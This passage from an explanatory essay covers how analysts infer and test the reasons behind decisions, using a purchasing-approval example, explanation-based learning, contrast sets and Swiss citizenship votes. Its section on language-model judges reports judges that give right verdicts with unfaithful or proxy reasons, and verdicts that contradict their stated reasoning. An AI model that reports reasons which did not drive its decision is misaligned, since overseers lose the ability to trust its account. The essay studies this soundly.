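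The amount of marking seemed to matter. In a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, each marked by several people, models mostly did better when the researchers counted every word anyone had marked than when they kept only the words everyone had marked. An organisation that asks approvers to agree on a single decisive phrase may therefore throw away useful evidence.

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write a free-text rationale before each answer and compared it with one trained on answers alone. Training with rationales raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four sets of arithmetic problems, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks in the study. It helped mostly on tasks that the model found hard. If an approval follows from one obvious fact, training a learner to write out the reasoning could make it less accurate.

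The rationales had a more consistent effect on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Training on answers alone made the model badly overconfident, and adding rationales reduced this overconfidence on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks that improved most, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 51 percentage points without rationales and 6 with them. Better calibration could help a purchasing department even if accuracy did not improve, because a learner with realistic confidence can pass doubtful requests to a person.

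However, GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, not the people who had labelled the data. Zhu and colleagues kept a rationale only if it led to the right answer, the same test Nunes and colleagues used for their simulated reasons, and a rationale can pass that test even if nobody labelled the data for that reason.

Training on the human explanations in e-SNLI did not guarantee good performance on other datasets. Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, trained two language models to give both a label and an explanation, then tested them on 19 unfamiliar datasets. One model trained on e-SNLI had an F1 score above 0.8 on that dataset's own test cases but 0.54 on unfamiliar ones. F1 accounts for both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1.

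One of the 19 datasets, HANS, consists of sentence pairs built to expose common shortcuts. Guessing would score about 0.5, and the two e-SNLI models whose results Yang and colleagues break down by dataset scored 0.52 and 0.58. A model trained on fact-checking claims with explanations by GPT-3 scored 0.66, so its higher score did not come from human-written explanations. The fact-checking examples were also longer and covered different subjects, which may explain the difference.

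Yang and colleagues compared models trained on different sets of explained examples, so the results don't show how a model trained on labels alone would have done. Alexis Ross and colleagues (2022), whose experiments Yang and colleagues review, found that learning to explain made models more robust to misleading cues when there was little training data.

### Rewarding a model for giving people's reasons

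Wang and colleagues, some of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, studied language models that act as judges. A judge compares two answers to a request, lists reasons and predicts which answer people would prefer. Developers use these predictions to train other models, so a judge that has learned a proxy passes it on to those models.

Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of people's reasons that a judge also gives. They used GPT-5 to make the HelpSteer3 checklists, and kept cases with three to seven points. Each judge then listed five reasons, and another language model scored how well each of them matched each human point, from 0 to 1. The formula is

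RC = (1/N) Σ S_k / |R_k|

where N is the number of cases, |R_k| is the number of human points in case k, and S_k is the highest total score from pairing the judge's reasons with the human points. A reason can count towards only one point, so a judge can't cover several points with one vague remark.

In one case, a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and the idea that people should play in advance to relieve stress. The human checklist had four points:

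- The first answer left out the name "Tips".
- The first answer used hashtags, which were unsuitable for the advertisements.
- The first answer broke the character limit.
- The second answer left out the idea of playing in advance.

Both o3 and o3-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, correctly chose the second answer. The larger model, o3, gave three of the four points, scoring 75%, while o3-mini scored zero. The smaller model listed the second answer's emojis as a strength and cited its heading, "Under 100 Characters", but did not check the length. That heading is an unreliable proxy for meeting the limit because it can also appear above an advertisement that is too long.

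Across 1,000 cases, Wang and colleagues also found that o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the points humans made. They call correct verdicts with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but the results don't show that the models intended to deceive.

A score of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one person's reasons a second person would give. The checklists also combine comments from several annotators, so scoring 100% would mean giving a set of reasons that perhaps no individual had. And since each judge listed only five reasons, it could score at most 71% on a case with seven points. These limits apply to all 19 models, so they don't explain the difference between o3 and o3-mini.

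The scores barely changed when a quite different model did the matching. The ranking of the judges was also similar on 207 creative-writing cases with different annotators.

The researchers then used human reasons as a training signal. They gave the judge a reward for each response:

reward = R_rationale × R_outcome

R_outcome is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, so good reasons get no reward if the verdict is wrong. R_rationale is higher if the judge gives more of the human reasons and lists them earlier. Suppose people gave four reasons, and the judge's first, second and fourth reasons match three of them. At each match, the researchers take the share of the judge's reasons so far that were matches, here 1, 1 and 3/4. They add these and divide by the number of human reasons, which gives 0.69. If the three matches came third, fourth and fifth, R_rationale would be 0.36.

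They compared this with training on verdicts alone. The figures are percentages:

| | Before training | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| Listed reasons that praise one answer without comparing it with the other | 17.8 | 62.0 | 0.05 |

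During training, the two judges earned almost the same reward for correct verdicts, so a developer who watched only that reward would not have seen their reasons diverge. The judge trained on verdicts alone increasingly gave reasons that took little checking, such as that one answer was more detailed.

Part of the rise from 25% to 37% may come from the judge learning what the checklists look like. The instructions for making them kept specific faults and discarded general praise, and the researchers prepared the training data in the same way. A judge could therefore raise its score by listing more faults, regardless of how it reached its verdict. This would fit the much smaller improvement on creative writing, where the checklists also include merits. A purchasing department that copied the method would lose many of its reasons for approving requests, since those are often merits.

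The verdicts improved as well. On JudgeBench, which tests judges on difficult questions of knowledge and reasoning, the larger of the two models scored 82.0% after training with reasons and 75.7% after training on verdicts alone. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges can detect subtle errors without being swayed by attractive style, it scored 87.1% with reasons and 84.9% with verdicts alone. The RM-Bench result is more direct evidence that human reasons made the judge less dependent on a proxy, but the difference is small.

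Wang and colleagues also used each judge to train a language model. The model trained with the judge that had learned from reasons scored 69% on creative writing, and the other model scored 62%. On difficult general requests they scored 21% and 19%, a difference within the margin of error.

### When the right reasons are only words

Rationale consistency has the same limit as Zhao and colleagues' check of written grounds, because the reasons a judge lists may not have determined its verdict. A purchasing learner could approve every familiar supplier and then write "passed the security check" because that is what approvers usually write. It would earn the full reward whenever its verdict was right, even though the security check had no effect on its decision.

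When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons in one experiment, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons. Multiplying the reward for reasons by the reward for verdicts discourages such contradictions, but it doesn't make the verdict depend on the reasons. The paper cites earlier work which found that a model's written reasoning often justifies a biased decision without having caused it.

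Ross and colleagues' penalty is less prone to this problem because it acts on the model's sensitivity to a feature, not on what the model writes. It is harder to apply to free text, where an irrelevant consideration may be spread over many words. Ross and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with images, because a single pixel means little on its own.

The human reasons may be wrong too, since annotators don't always know why they approved something. Suppose the purchasing approvers rely on the security check but habitually write "we've used them for years". Training on those notes would reward the learner for citing familiarity and raise its rationale consistency. If the department used the notes to decide which features to penalise, it would mark the security check as irrelevant and leave familiarity, the proxy, unpenalised.

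Asking approvers for minimally revised cases would not fully solve this. An approver who believes that familiarity matters may change only the supplier's history and mark the new version as refused, even though they would have approved it as a real request. The department would get better evidence by mixing some revised requests into the approvers' ordinary work and recording their verdicts.

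## How does explanation-based learning draw a rule from one decision?

Training a learner on approvers' notes takes at least dozens of notes, and often thousands. Explanation-based learning, a method from the 1980s, can draw a general rule from a single approval because the program uses background knowledge to work out why the case deserved its verdict. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, unified several earlier programs in one procedure. DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, criticised that procedure and proposed changes.

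The procedure needs four inputs:

- The goal concept defines what the program should learn to recognise, such as requests that deserve approval.
- The training example is one case that fits the definition.
- The domain theory is a set of background rules and facts.
- The operationality criterion specifies which terms may appear in the finished rule. They are usually things that someone can observe or look up in a new case.

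Without the last input, the program could simply return the definition it was given, and there would be nothing to learn.

### One approved purchase

Suppose the purchasing department now stores the dates of security checks and approves request 57. The request is dated 10 June and comes from a supplier called Alder, which passed its check on 1 March of the same year. It is a rush request for £3,200 with a quotation attached, and the firm has used Alder before.

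The goal concept is that a request deserves approval if its supplier is low-risk on the date of the request. The domain theory has four rules:

1. A supplier is low-risk on any day when its security clearance is current.
2. A clearance is current for 365 days after the supplier passes a check.
3. A supplier is also low-risk if it has no access to the firm's systems or premises.
4. A request for less than £5,000 needs only one signature.

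The finished rule may use only facts that the purchasing system stores. Mitchell and colleagues divide the work into explaining and generalising, which here come to four steps:

1. **Prove that the example fits the goal.** Alder passed its check 101 days before the request, so its clearance was current (rule 2). Alder was therefore low-risk (rule 1), and request 57 deserved approval.
2. **Discard the facts that the proof did not use.** The proof used the supplier, the date of the request and the date of the check. Price, rush status, the quotation and previous use all drop out. Rule 4 mentions price, but it played no part in the proof.
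3. **Replace constants with variables.** Request 57 becomes any request r, Alder becomes any supplier s, and the two dates become d and c.
4. **State the rule in usable terms.** Approve request r, dated d, if its supplier s passed a security check on date c and 0 ≤ d − c ≤ 365.

This program can rule out the rush as a factor from one decision because nothing in its theory connects a rush with risk, whereas a statistical learner would need other cases.

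The third step takes care because the program must turn some numbers into variables and keep others. If it had turned every number into a variable, it would have lost the 365-day limit, and if it had kept the 101 days, the rule would have been too narrow. Mitchell and colleagues work backwards from the goal through each background rule in the proof, finding what must be true for that rule to apply. Some earlier researchers had assumed that replacing constants with variables would always be enough.

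In one example, a box stands safely on an end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, and the program's theory gives end tables a default weight of 5. The program proves that the box is lighter than the table, ignores the objects' colours and owners, and concludes that anything can safely go on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5. A program that looked for common features in many examples would have to consider a vast number of simpler features before it tried that product.

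### The same approval with one background rule changed

Suppose the person who wrote the theory believed that the firm vets every supplier before its first order, and so wrote rule 2 as "a clearance is current if the firm has used the supplier before". The program can still prove that request 57 deserved approval, but the proof now relies on the firm's past use of Alder instead of the date of Alder's check. The finished rule is therefore to approve any request from a supplier that the firm has used before. This is the same proxy as in the original purchasing record, but it now has a valid proof.

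If rule 2 had limited clearances to 90 days, the program would have found no proof. It couldn't have determined whether the limit was wrong, the approval was a mistake, or the approver had relied on something outside the theory.

So the explanation is only as reliable as the theory behind it. Even a correct theory shows why an approval would be justified, which may not be why the approver gave it. If the approver passed request 57 from habit, without opening the security file, the facts and the proof would be the same. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates three claims that people often confuse: that a model predicts a decision, that it gives a plausible rationale for the decision, and that it explains the decision. The last claim needs evidence that connects the account to whatever produced the decision. A proof from the firm's policy contains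 no such evidence.

The method's inventors mostly wanted programs that performed well, and keeping to an expert's real reasons can get in the way of that. DeJong and Mooney hoped that programs would learn by watching experts, who would then not have to describe their methods. In one of their examples, a robot arm learns to assemble a miniature bench from a demonstration with three straight-line moves and a rotation. They wanted the program to replace the first two moves and the rotation with one faster movement already available to it. The robot would then build benches better than its teacher, but its procedure would no longer describe what the teacher did. Similarly, an analyst who improved an approver's reasoning would get a better policy but a less accurate account of how the approver decided.

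### Rules that are too narrow

The rule from request 57 gives a sufficient condition for approval, so a request may not meet it and still deserve approval. A stationery firm with no access to the premises would qualify under rule 3, but the program would need a second example, with a different proof, to learn a rule that covers such firms.

In principle, the program could derive both rules without examples, because the theory already implies them. Mitchell and colleagues accept this but point out that a theory can imply far too many rules to be worth listing. Defining a cup as something stable, liftable and open at the top allows countless designs that nobody will make, and examples direct the program to the ones that exist. Past approvals could likewise show which grounds in a long purchasing policy come up in practice.

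DeJong and Mooney thought the procedure generalized too little from its examples. In one of their examples, a program reads a story in which a kidnapper telephones the victim's father to demand a ransom. The call is part of the proof that the plan works, so the program would learn a concept of kidnapping that requires a telephone, although a letter would do. They proposed ending the explanation at a general concept the program already has, such as communicating, and leaving out the details below it. In the purchasing case, the explanation could end at "the clearance is current". The rule would then cover a supplier that had gained its clearance in some other way.

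The rule would also be harder to apply, because someone would have to check whether the clearance was current. DeJong and Mooney argue that a fixed list of usable terms can't settle how general to make a rule, since the same term can be easy to apply in one case and hopeless in another. "Provable" is easy to apply to 2 + 2 = 4, but in 1986 nobody knew whether it applied to Fermat's Last Theorem. A purchasing officer might confirm a local supplier's clearance in a minute but spend weeks checking a foreign subcontractor's.

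### Incomplete, wrong and intractable theories

Mitchell and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a complete theory for most real tasks. With an incomplete theory, only part of the proof can be completed. For instance, no economic theory can prove why a particular share doubled in price over a year. But a theory can still suggest that the company's cash reserves might be relevant and that its president's middle initial is not, which shortens the list of candidate reasons.

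A theory can also be incomplete because its terms are vague. When Boven and colleagues coded a Dutch insolvency provision by hand, they left its vague terms to language models and past judgments, but still needed an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar to help code the rest. Few purchasing departments would put as much work into a theory of their own.

A wrong theory is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. DeJong and Mooney consider a program that takes the rule that handles make suitcases liftable and applies it to cups. It would accept a cup with a suitcase handle across the top, like a small pail, although nobody could drink from the cup while lifting it because their hand would be in the way. Checking every such interaction in advance would be impossibly slow, so they suggest waiting for a failure and then searching the old proof for the step responsible. In 1986, they knew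 of no program that did this. According to the University of Texas at Austin Artificial Intelligence Lab's *Publications* page, the lab's research on explanation-based learning later led to work on theory refinement, in which programs correct their own background rules.

To use this remedy on approvals, an analyst has to decide what counts as a failure. If a supplier with a current clearance causes a breach, the firm has reason to change its policy, but the approver may well have followed the old policy exactly. A theory about the approver's reasons fails only when it conflicts with the approver's decisions, for example if the approver refuses a supplier whose clearance is current.

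A theory can also be inconsistent. The stacking theory includes an assumption that an end table weighs 5 and a rule that calculates weight from volume and density, which could give a different answer for the same table. If the purchasing theory contained both versions of rule 2, request 57 would have two proofs and would yield two different rules. If a repeat supplier last passed a check two years ago, its clearance would be current under one rule and lapsed under the other.

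Finally, a theory can be complete but intractable, so that nobody could finish a proof with it. The rules of chess determine whether an opening move is good, but no player or program could work through all the games that might follow. People instead use rough substitutes, such as the idea that a king surrounded by friendly pieces is safe. Approvers presumably also use rough substitutes for an aim like "buy whatever serves the firm best in the long run". If so, an analyst who explains every approval by that aim will miss the reasons the approvers actually used.

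### Combining explanations with many cases

When a theory is too weak to support proofs, a program can use it together with a larger record. Mitchell and colleagues describe three early designs that differ in when the program constructs its explanations.

Michael Lebowitz's program UNIMEM searched the voting records of members of the US Congress for patterns, such as midwestern members voting for farm subsidies, and then tried to explain them from background knowledge. Applied to purchasing, such a program would find that approvals go to repeat suppliers and look for a link between familiarity and low risk. With the original rule 2, it would find no such link, which would be a useful warning. But "a firm we know is less likely to let us down" is the sort of thing people put in a domain theory, and the program would then accept the proxy as a reason for approval.

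A second design explains each case separately and uses the resulting rules, instead of the raw cases, to narrow the possibilities. It needs fewer cases than ordinary learning, but the theory still doesn't justify its final generalisation. A third design, by Smadar Kedar-Cabelli, merges explanations. If one cup is graspable because it has a handle and another because it is conical, the combined rule accepts either. Merging request 57 with an approval for the stationery firm would give "the supplier passed a check in the last 365 days, or has no access", which covers all the theory's grounds for approval.

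### An expert explains seven claims

*Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (Možina, Žabkar and colleagues, 2006) describes a method that works without a domain theory. An expert explains a few cases, and a program learns rules from those explanations and many unexplained cases. The expert only has to say what mattered in those few cases, which is much easier than writing down everything relevant to the subject.

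One example uses three applications for credit. Mrs Brown, who is rich but doesn't pay regularly, gets credit, and so does Miss White, who pays regularly but isn't rich. The manager refuses Mr Grey, who is neither rich nor a regular payer. Both successful applicants are blonde and Mr Grey isn't, so "approve if blonde" matches all three decisions. The expert then explains that Mrs Brown got credit because she is rich. After that, a rule can account for her case only if being rich is one of its conditions, which rules out "approve if blonde" but allows "approve if rich". It also allows "approve if rich and blonde", because a rule must include the stated reason but can include other conditions too.

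Možina and colleagues tested the method on Bench-Capon's welfare benefit. Bench-Capon was a co-author, but the colleagues who ran the learning experiments did not know the rules. They used 1,680 claims for learning and another 720 for testing. Without explanations, the program found six rules for refusing claims and was 99% accurate. Five were right or nearly right, and the sixth wrongly refused anyone over 89. The program missed both distance rules and most of the rules on contributions.

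The program repeatedly split the learning data, trained on one part and tested on the other. The expert then explained the claim it most often got wrong, and the program learned again with that explanation added. The paper reports that the expert explained seven claims in total, but it individually describes only six, four about contributions and two about distance. An explanation that the hospital was too far away for an in-patient's spouse removed the false rule about age and produced a rule about distance. The final rules were 99.8% accurate, with one error in the 720 test claims. The distance thresholds were slightly off, at 735 instead of 750.

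The program's rules on contributions remained incomplete, partly because of how the expert explained them. Two missed contributions are enough to refuse a claim, but the expert cited three in the first claim, and the program learned a rule that required all three. It got one test claim wrong, from a man who had missed two contributions in a combination that no rule covered. An explanation that lists more than necessary produces a rule that is too narrow, as a long list of recorded reasons does in the formal models of precedent.

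The program never learned that men qualify at 65, not 60. Every man between those ages in the learning data also failed some other condition, so ignoring sex caused no errors, and no claim from a man in that age range went to the expert. Steging and colleagues list this study among those that did not recover all six conditions. The weakness is that the method questions the expert only when it finds errors. In the purchasing record with the security-check column added, the rule that also accepted familiar suppliers matched every verdict, so the program would find no errors and have nothing to ask.

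It would do better on the record without that column. The rule "approve repeat suppliers" gets the two accepted new suppliers wrong there, so the program would pick them out. An approver who remembered them might answer that both had passed the check. The program couldn't use that answer directly, since it accepts only explanations based on recorded features, but the department would know which column to add.

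Explanations also helped when some verdicts were wrong. Možina and colleagues replaced a share of the verdicts in the learning data with random ones, about half of which would be right by chance. With 20% replaced, the program was 92.0% accurate with the explained claims and 88.7% without. With 40% replaced, the figures were 85.0% and 83.3%. But the explained claims always kept their correct verdicts, and the explanations the paper describes gave true grounds for refusal. When approvers explain their own old decisions, the verdicts and the reasons won't always be correct.

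### Language models as the source of explanations

Because a language model has absorbed a great deal of background knowledge, it can propose an explanation without anyone writing a domain theory. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to apply explanation-based learning to the mistakes of AI agents that work with software tools. For each failed task, the language model receives a log of what the agent did and a log of the correct steps. It identifies the reasoning error that caused the failure, removes task-specific details, and writes an if–then rule. In one case, an agent had tried to look up a complicated family relationship in a single query, and the resulting rule was to identify the people in between one at a time.

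The researchers keep a rule only if it improves the agent's performance on the task it came from. They then prune the collection by minimising

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) grows with the total length of the rules H, and L(D | H) measures how well those rules correct the failures D. The software deletes a rule, or widens it from one tool to a whole category, if the saving in length outweighs any loss in the second term. When the agent meets a new task, the software adds the most relevant rules to its instructions.

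These are the results for Llama 3.2, a small model from 2024, on two sets of tasks, as percentages of correct answers:

| | ToolHop | ToolHop, new tools | BFCL | BFCL, new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 26.5 | 35.1 | 50.1 | 45.0 |
| All proposed rules | 27.6 | 42.1 | 54.8 | 47.6 |
| After pruning | 31.1 | 43.1 | 56.6 | 48.5 |

The gains on tools the agent had never used suggest that the rules are general, but the ToolHop tests had only 70 and 51 questions, so the final gains there were about three and four questions. Rules from Llama 3.2's failures also raised OpenAI's o1-mini from 53.2% to 57.4% on ToolHop, while GPT-4o fell from 58.1% to 57.4%, a difference within the margin of error. o1-mini and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and newer models may make fewer of the mistakes the rules correct.

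Approval records would be harder to learn from in this way. Gao and colleagues had the correct steps for each task, whereas an approval log contains only the verdict. Their test also shows only that a rule is useful, which is enough for an agent but not for someone who wants to know why an approver said yes. For example, "Approve repeat suppliers" would pass the test on request 57 whether or not that was the approver's reason.

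Other researchers combine a language model's proposals with statistics from many cases, much as the early hybrids did. In *RLIE* (2025), a language model writes candidate rules in ordinary language, logistic regression weights each one, and the system revises the rules in response to its errors. The paper warns that such rules can still encode spurious correlations in the data.

Of these projects, the closest to explaining human decisions is *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), in which Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained language models to write out reasoning about people's choices between gambles, with rewards based on outcomes. They report strong predictions and high-quality explanations. Wang regards reasoning that helps to predict choices as better evidence than a rationale that only sounds plausible, but still not enough. Even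 if the model used that reasoning to reach its prediction, the person may have chosen in some other way.

A language model asked to explain request 57 would also need an assumption in place of rule 2. It might assume that clearances expire after a year, or that long-standing suppliers are safe, and its explanation could read equally well either way. In the 1986 method, the assumption is a line in the domain theory, where the purchasing department could find and correct it, whereas a language model may never state its assumption unless the department asks.

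## How can an inferred reason be checked?

Suppose a decision tree, a language model or a proof from the firm's policy leads an analyst to conclude that the purchasing department's approvals depended on the supplier's security check. The analyst may mean that the approver relied on the check or that the learner does. These claims need different evidence, because a learner can reproduce an approver's verdicts by relying on the supplier's familiarity instead. The learner is much easier to test, because the department can run it on thousands of altered requests without one answer affecting the next. An approver takes time over each request, may realise that some are tests, and may no longer decide as they used to.

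### Contrast sets for the learner

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a way to test language software. An expert takes a case from an ordinary test set and makes small changes that would usually alter the right answer. Formally, a contrast set for case x is a sample from

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

where y′ is the right answer for the altered case x′, d measures how much two cases differ, and ε is a small limit. In practice, the experts used their own judgement about which changes were small. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets the original and every altered version right.

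A purchasing department could test an inferred reason by taking an approved request from a familiar supplier that had passed its check, then changing one fact at a time. If the check has lapsed, the request should be refused. If the supplier is new but has passed the check, the request should still be approved. A learner that approves only familiar suppliers gets both altered requests wrong, while one that approves any supplier that is familiar or has passed the check gets only the lapsed check wrong.

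Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets by altering existing test cases. For most of the datasets, each alteration took one to three minutes, so 1,000 would take 17 to 50 hours. The models, which all date from 2020 or earlier, did worse on the altered cases in every dataset. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, while people did about equally well on both versions.

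Consistency scores have to be compared with what they would be if mistakes on the original and altered versions were unrelated. On the film reviews, that would be about 79%, close to BERT's score of 77.8%. A program that analyses grammar scored well below the comparison figure. In sentences such as "They demanded talks with great urgency", it had to determine whether "with" belonged to "demanded" or "talks". It was right for 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the altered ones. If its mistakes had been unrelated, it would have got both versions right about 30% of the time, but it did so only 17.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the program could almost never change its answer when the end of the phrase changed.

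Newer models can fail in the same way, as Lai and colleagues found with their crossed questions in 2026.

According to Gardner and colleagues, contrast sets "only have negative predictive power". A wrong answer shows that the learner does not fully follow the proposed reason. A learner that follows a different rule could still get a perfect score, because experts can't try every alteration and the two rules may give the same answers on the ones they tried. Someone also has to know the right answers, as with the dedicated test sets for the welfare benefit, and for an approval record those answers must come from the approver.

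### Changing the learner's inputs

An analyst who doesn't know the right verdicts can still change one input and see whether the learner's output changes. Suppose the analyst reverses only the previous-use column in all 100 past requests. A learner that goes only by the check changes no verdicts, while one that goes only by familiarity changes all 100. A learner with the rule "passed the check or is familiar" changes 38, because it now approves the unchecked suppliers.

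If altering the column changes the learner's decision, the learner uses that column, but it may also be using the column when the decision stays the same. Under the rule "passed the check or is familiar", a familiar supplier that has passed will still be approved if the analyst reverses only one of those facts. Only reversing both leads to a refusal, so the analyst should also change inputs in combination. If the learner reads covering emails as well as columns, the analyst also has to remove any mention in the emails of the firm's long relationship with the supplier.

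The analyst can test a language model's written reasons in the same way. If the model approves a request and cites a passed check, the analyst can change the result to a fail and run the model again. If the model still approves, the check was at most one of several reasons that would each have been enough for approval.

Reversing inputs creates combinations the approver may never have seen, such as a familiar supplier without a check. The learner's output on these combinations is evidence only about the learner.

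### New verdicts from the approver

To test the claim about the approver, the department needs verdicts on requests where the candidate reasons lead to different results. Few ordinary requests meet this condition. The rules "approve if the supplier has passed the check" and "approve if the supplier is familiar" give different results on 2% of past requests, those from new suppliers that had passed. If future requests are similar, the chance that n random requests include at least one such case is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which first reaches 95% at n = 149. If the approver makes no mistakes, one request chosen to distinguish the rules is enough, such as a request from a familiar supplier whose check has lapsed.

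Random requests may never distinguish the rule "passed the check" from "passed the check or is familiar". These rules disagree only about familiar suppliers that have not passed, and the record has none. Their true share of requests could be zero, and even if it were 3%, a record of 100 requests would contain none about 5% of the time.

Approvers do make mistakes. Suppose that on each contrast case the approver has the same chance, e, of giving a verdict that goes against their own reason, and that the mistakes are independent. The analyst can then use an odd number of contrast cases and accept the reason that fits most of the verdicts. If e is 10%, the majority of three verdicts is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. This table gives the smallest odd number of cases for which the majority is right at least 95% of the time, and how many random requests would have a 95% chance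 of including that many disagreements:

| Approver's error rate | Chosen contrast cases | Random requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 149 |
| 10% | 3 | 313 |
| 15% | 5 | 456 |
| 20% | 7 | 590 |

The department can estimate an approver's error rate, e, by submitting the same requests twice, some weeks apart. If mistakes are independent, the two verdicts agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². An approver whose verdicts agree 75% of the time would have an error rate of about 15% and need five contrast cases. Answers about invented cases may be especially unreliable. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight prominent survey experiments and found that much of the variation in people's answers was effectively random noise (*Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, 2026).

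Repeating cases doesn't help if the approver makes the same mistake every time, as someone who approves everything from habit would. But a habit of approving makes refusals more informative than approvals. Suppose an approver approves 20% of the requests they mean to refuse, and refuses 2% of those they mean to approve. They are then 40 times as likely to refuse a familiar supplier whose check has lapsed if they go by the check as if they go by familiarity (80% against 2%). They are only about five times as likely to approve that supplier if they go by familiarity as if they go by the check (98% against 20%).

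Contrast cases work best when mixed in with ordinary requests, because the approver then has no reason to take special care. If a case uses an invented order, someone must stop it before it reaches the supplier.

### Choosing cases on which the candidates disagree

A refusal of the familiar supplier with the lapsed check would rule out familiarity as a sufficient ground. It would still leave two possible rules, "passed the check" and "passed the check and is familiar". To choose the next case, the analyst can use a method called query by committee. Software applies every candidate rule to a pool of possible cases and picks one on which the rules split as evenly as possible. The approver gives a verdict, and the software discards the rules that predicted the opposite. These are the predictions of four candidates:

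| Approve if the supplier... | Familiar supplier, check lapsed | New supplier, check passed |
|---|---|---|
| has passed the check | Refuse | Approve |
| has passed the check or is familiar | Approve | Approve |
| has passed the check and is familiar | Refuse | Refuse |
| is familiar | Approve | Refuse |

All four rules approve familiar suppliers that have passed and refuse new ones that haven't, so more verdicts on those suppliers wouldn't help tell the rules apart. For each of the two kinds of request in the table, two of the rules approve and two refuse, and verdicts on both kinds identify a single rule if the approver makes no mistakes. The record already contains approvals of two new suppliers that had passed, but someone has to look up their security files to learn that they had.

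If the approver is wrong 10% of the time, the software should reduce a rule's weight when a verdict contradicts it, instead of discarding the rule. It multiplies the weight by 0.9 after a verdict that fits the rule and by 0.1 after one that doesn't, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Suppose the four rules start with equal weights, and the approver refuses the familiar supplier with the lapsed check and approves the new one that passed. "Passed the check" then has a weight of 81%, and the other three have 9%, 9% and 1%. The same two verdicts on another pair of requests would raise the 81% to 97.6%.

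An analyst can't count on one verdict to remove more than half the candidate reasons. An analyst who has 1,000 decision trees, as for some of the Harris County magistrates, should therefore expect to need at least ten verdicts to narrow them to one. Many of the trees may agree on every realistic case, and no number of verdicts would separate those trees.

Like inverse optimisation, query by committee can't find a reason that is missing from all the candidates. If the candidates all rely on the same proxy, they won't disagree, so the software will have nothing to ask about. The analyst can reduce this risk by adding reasons that colleagues suggest and by including some randomly chosen requests.

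### Randomised vignettes and real ballots

When there are many approvers, an analyst can ask them to judge randomised vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases whose features vary at random. The analyst can then measure each feature's effect by comparing approval rates. But people may decide differently when nothing is at stake, and the same doubt applied to the experiment with morphed mug shots.

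Swiss citizenship votes gave researchers a way to check inferred reasons. Until 2003, voters in some municipalities received a leaflet describing each foreign applicant for citizenship, then accepted or rejected the applicant by secret ballot. Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013), in *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, collected the leaflets and results for about 2,400 of these votes, held in 44 municipalities between 1970 and 2003. The voters gave no reasons, but the researchers had the same official information about each applicant.

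Country of origin mattered most. The share of "no" votes was 13 to 15 percentage points higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from richer northern and western European countries. Language skills had almost no effect. Some voters may have known an applicant or heard gossip, but Hainmueller and Hangartner calculate that such information would have had to influence votes enormously to explain the gap.

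When asked directly in a 2008 poll, however, 88% of Swiss voters said there should be no discrimination by country of origin in citizenship decisions, according to Washington Monthly's *xenophobia and citizenship in switzerland* (2013). The poll was national, so it didn't survey the same group that had cast the ballots.

In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) tested whether vignettes would come closer. In 2014 they surveyed 1,979 citizens of municipalities that had held such votes, and analysed the answers of those aged 30 or over who said they had taken part. The invented applicants varied in seven ways, including origin, education and language skills. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five formats and compared 21 estimated effects with those in the real ballots. They later tried one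 format on students and staff at a university in Zurich.

| How people saw the applicants | Average difference from the ballots, in points | Largest difference | People who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two side by side in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two described in text | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One described in text | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two in a table, must choose one | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
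| Same forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

The researchers reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly when they presented two applicants side by side in a table. They found no clear effect of origin when they used a single text description, although that format most resembled the real leaflets. An analyst who used only the text description would have missed the strongest influence on the votes.

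Lack of effort probably explains much of the difference between formats. Someone who accepts every applicant shows no effect of any feature. If 70% of people do this, and a feature raises refusals by 30 points among everyone else, the measured effect is 9 points.

Even the best format predicted that 21% of the actual applicants would be refused, but 37% were. Vignettes therefore seem better for comparing the influence of different considerations than for predicting how often people refuse. The match is also between averages, which can't show why any one person voted as they did or what voters took an applicant's origin to mean. Using other tests, Hainmueller and Hangartner estimate that about 40% of the discrimination by origin came from assumptions about how well different groups had integrated, and about 60% from hostility to them.

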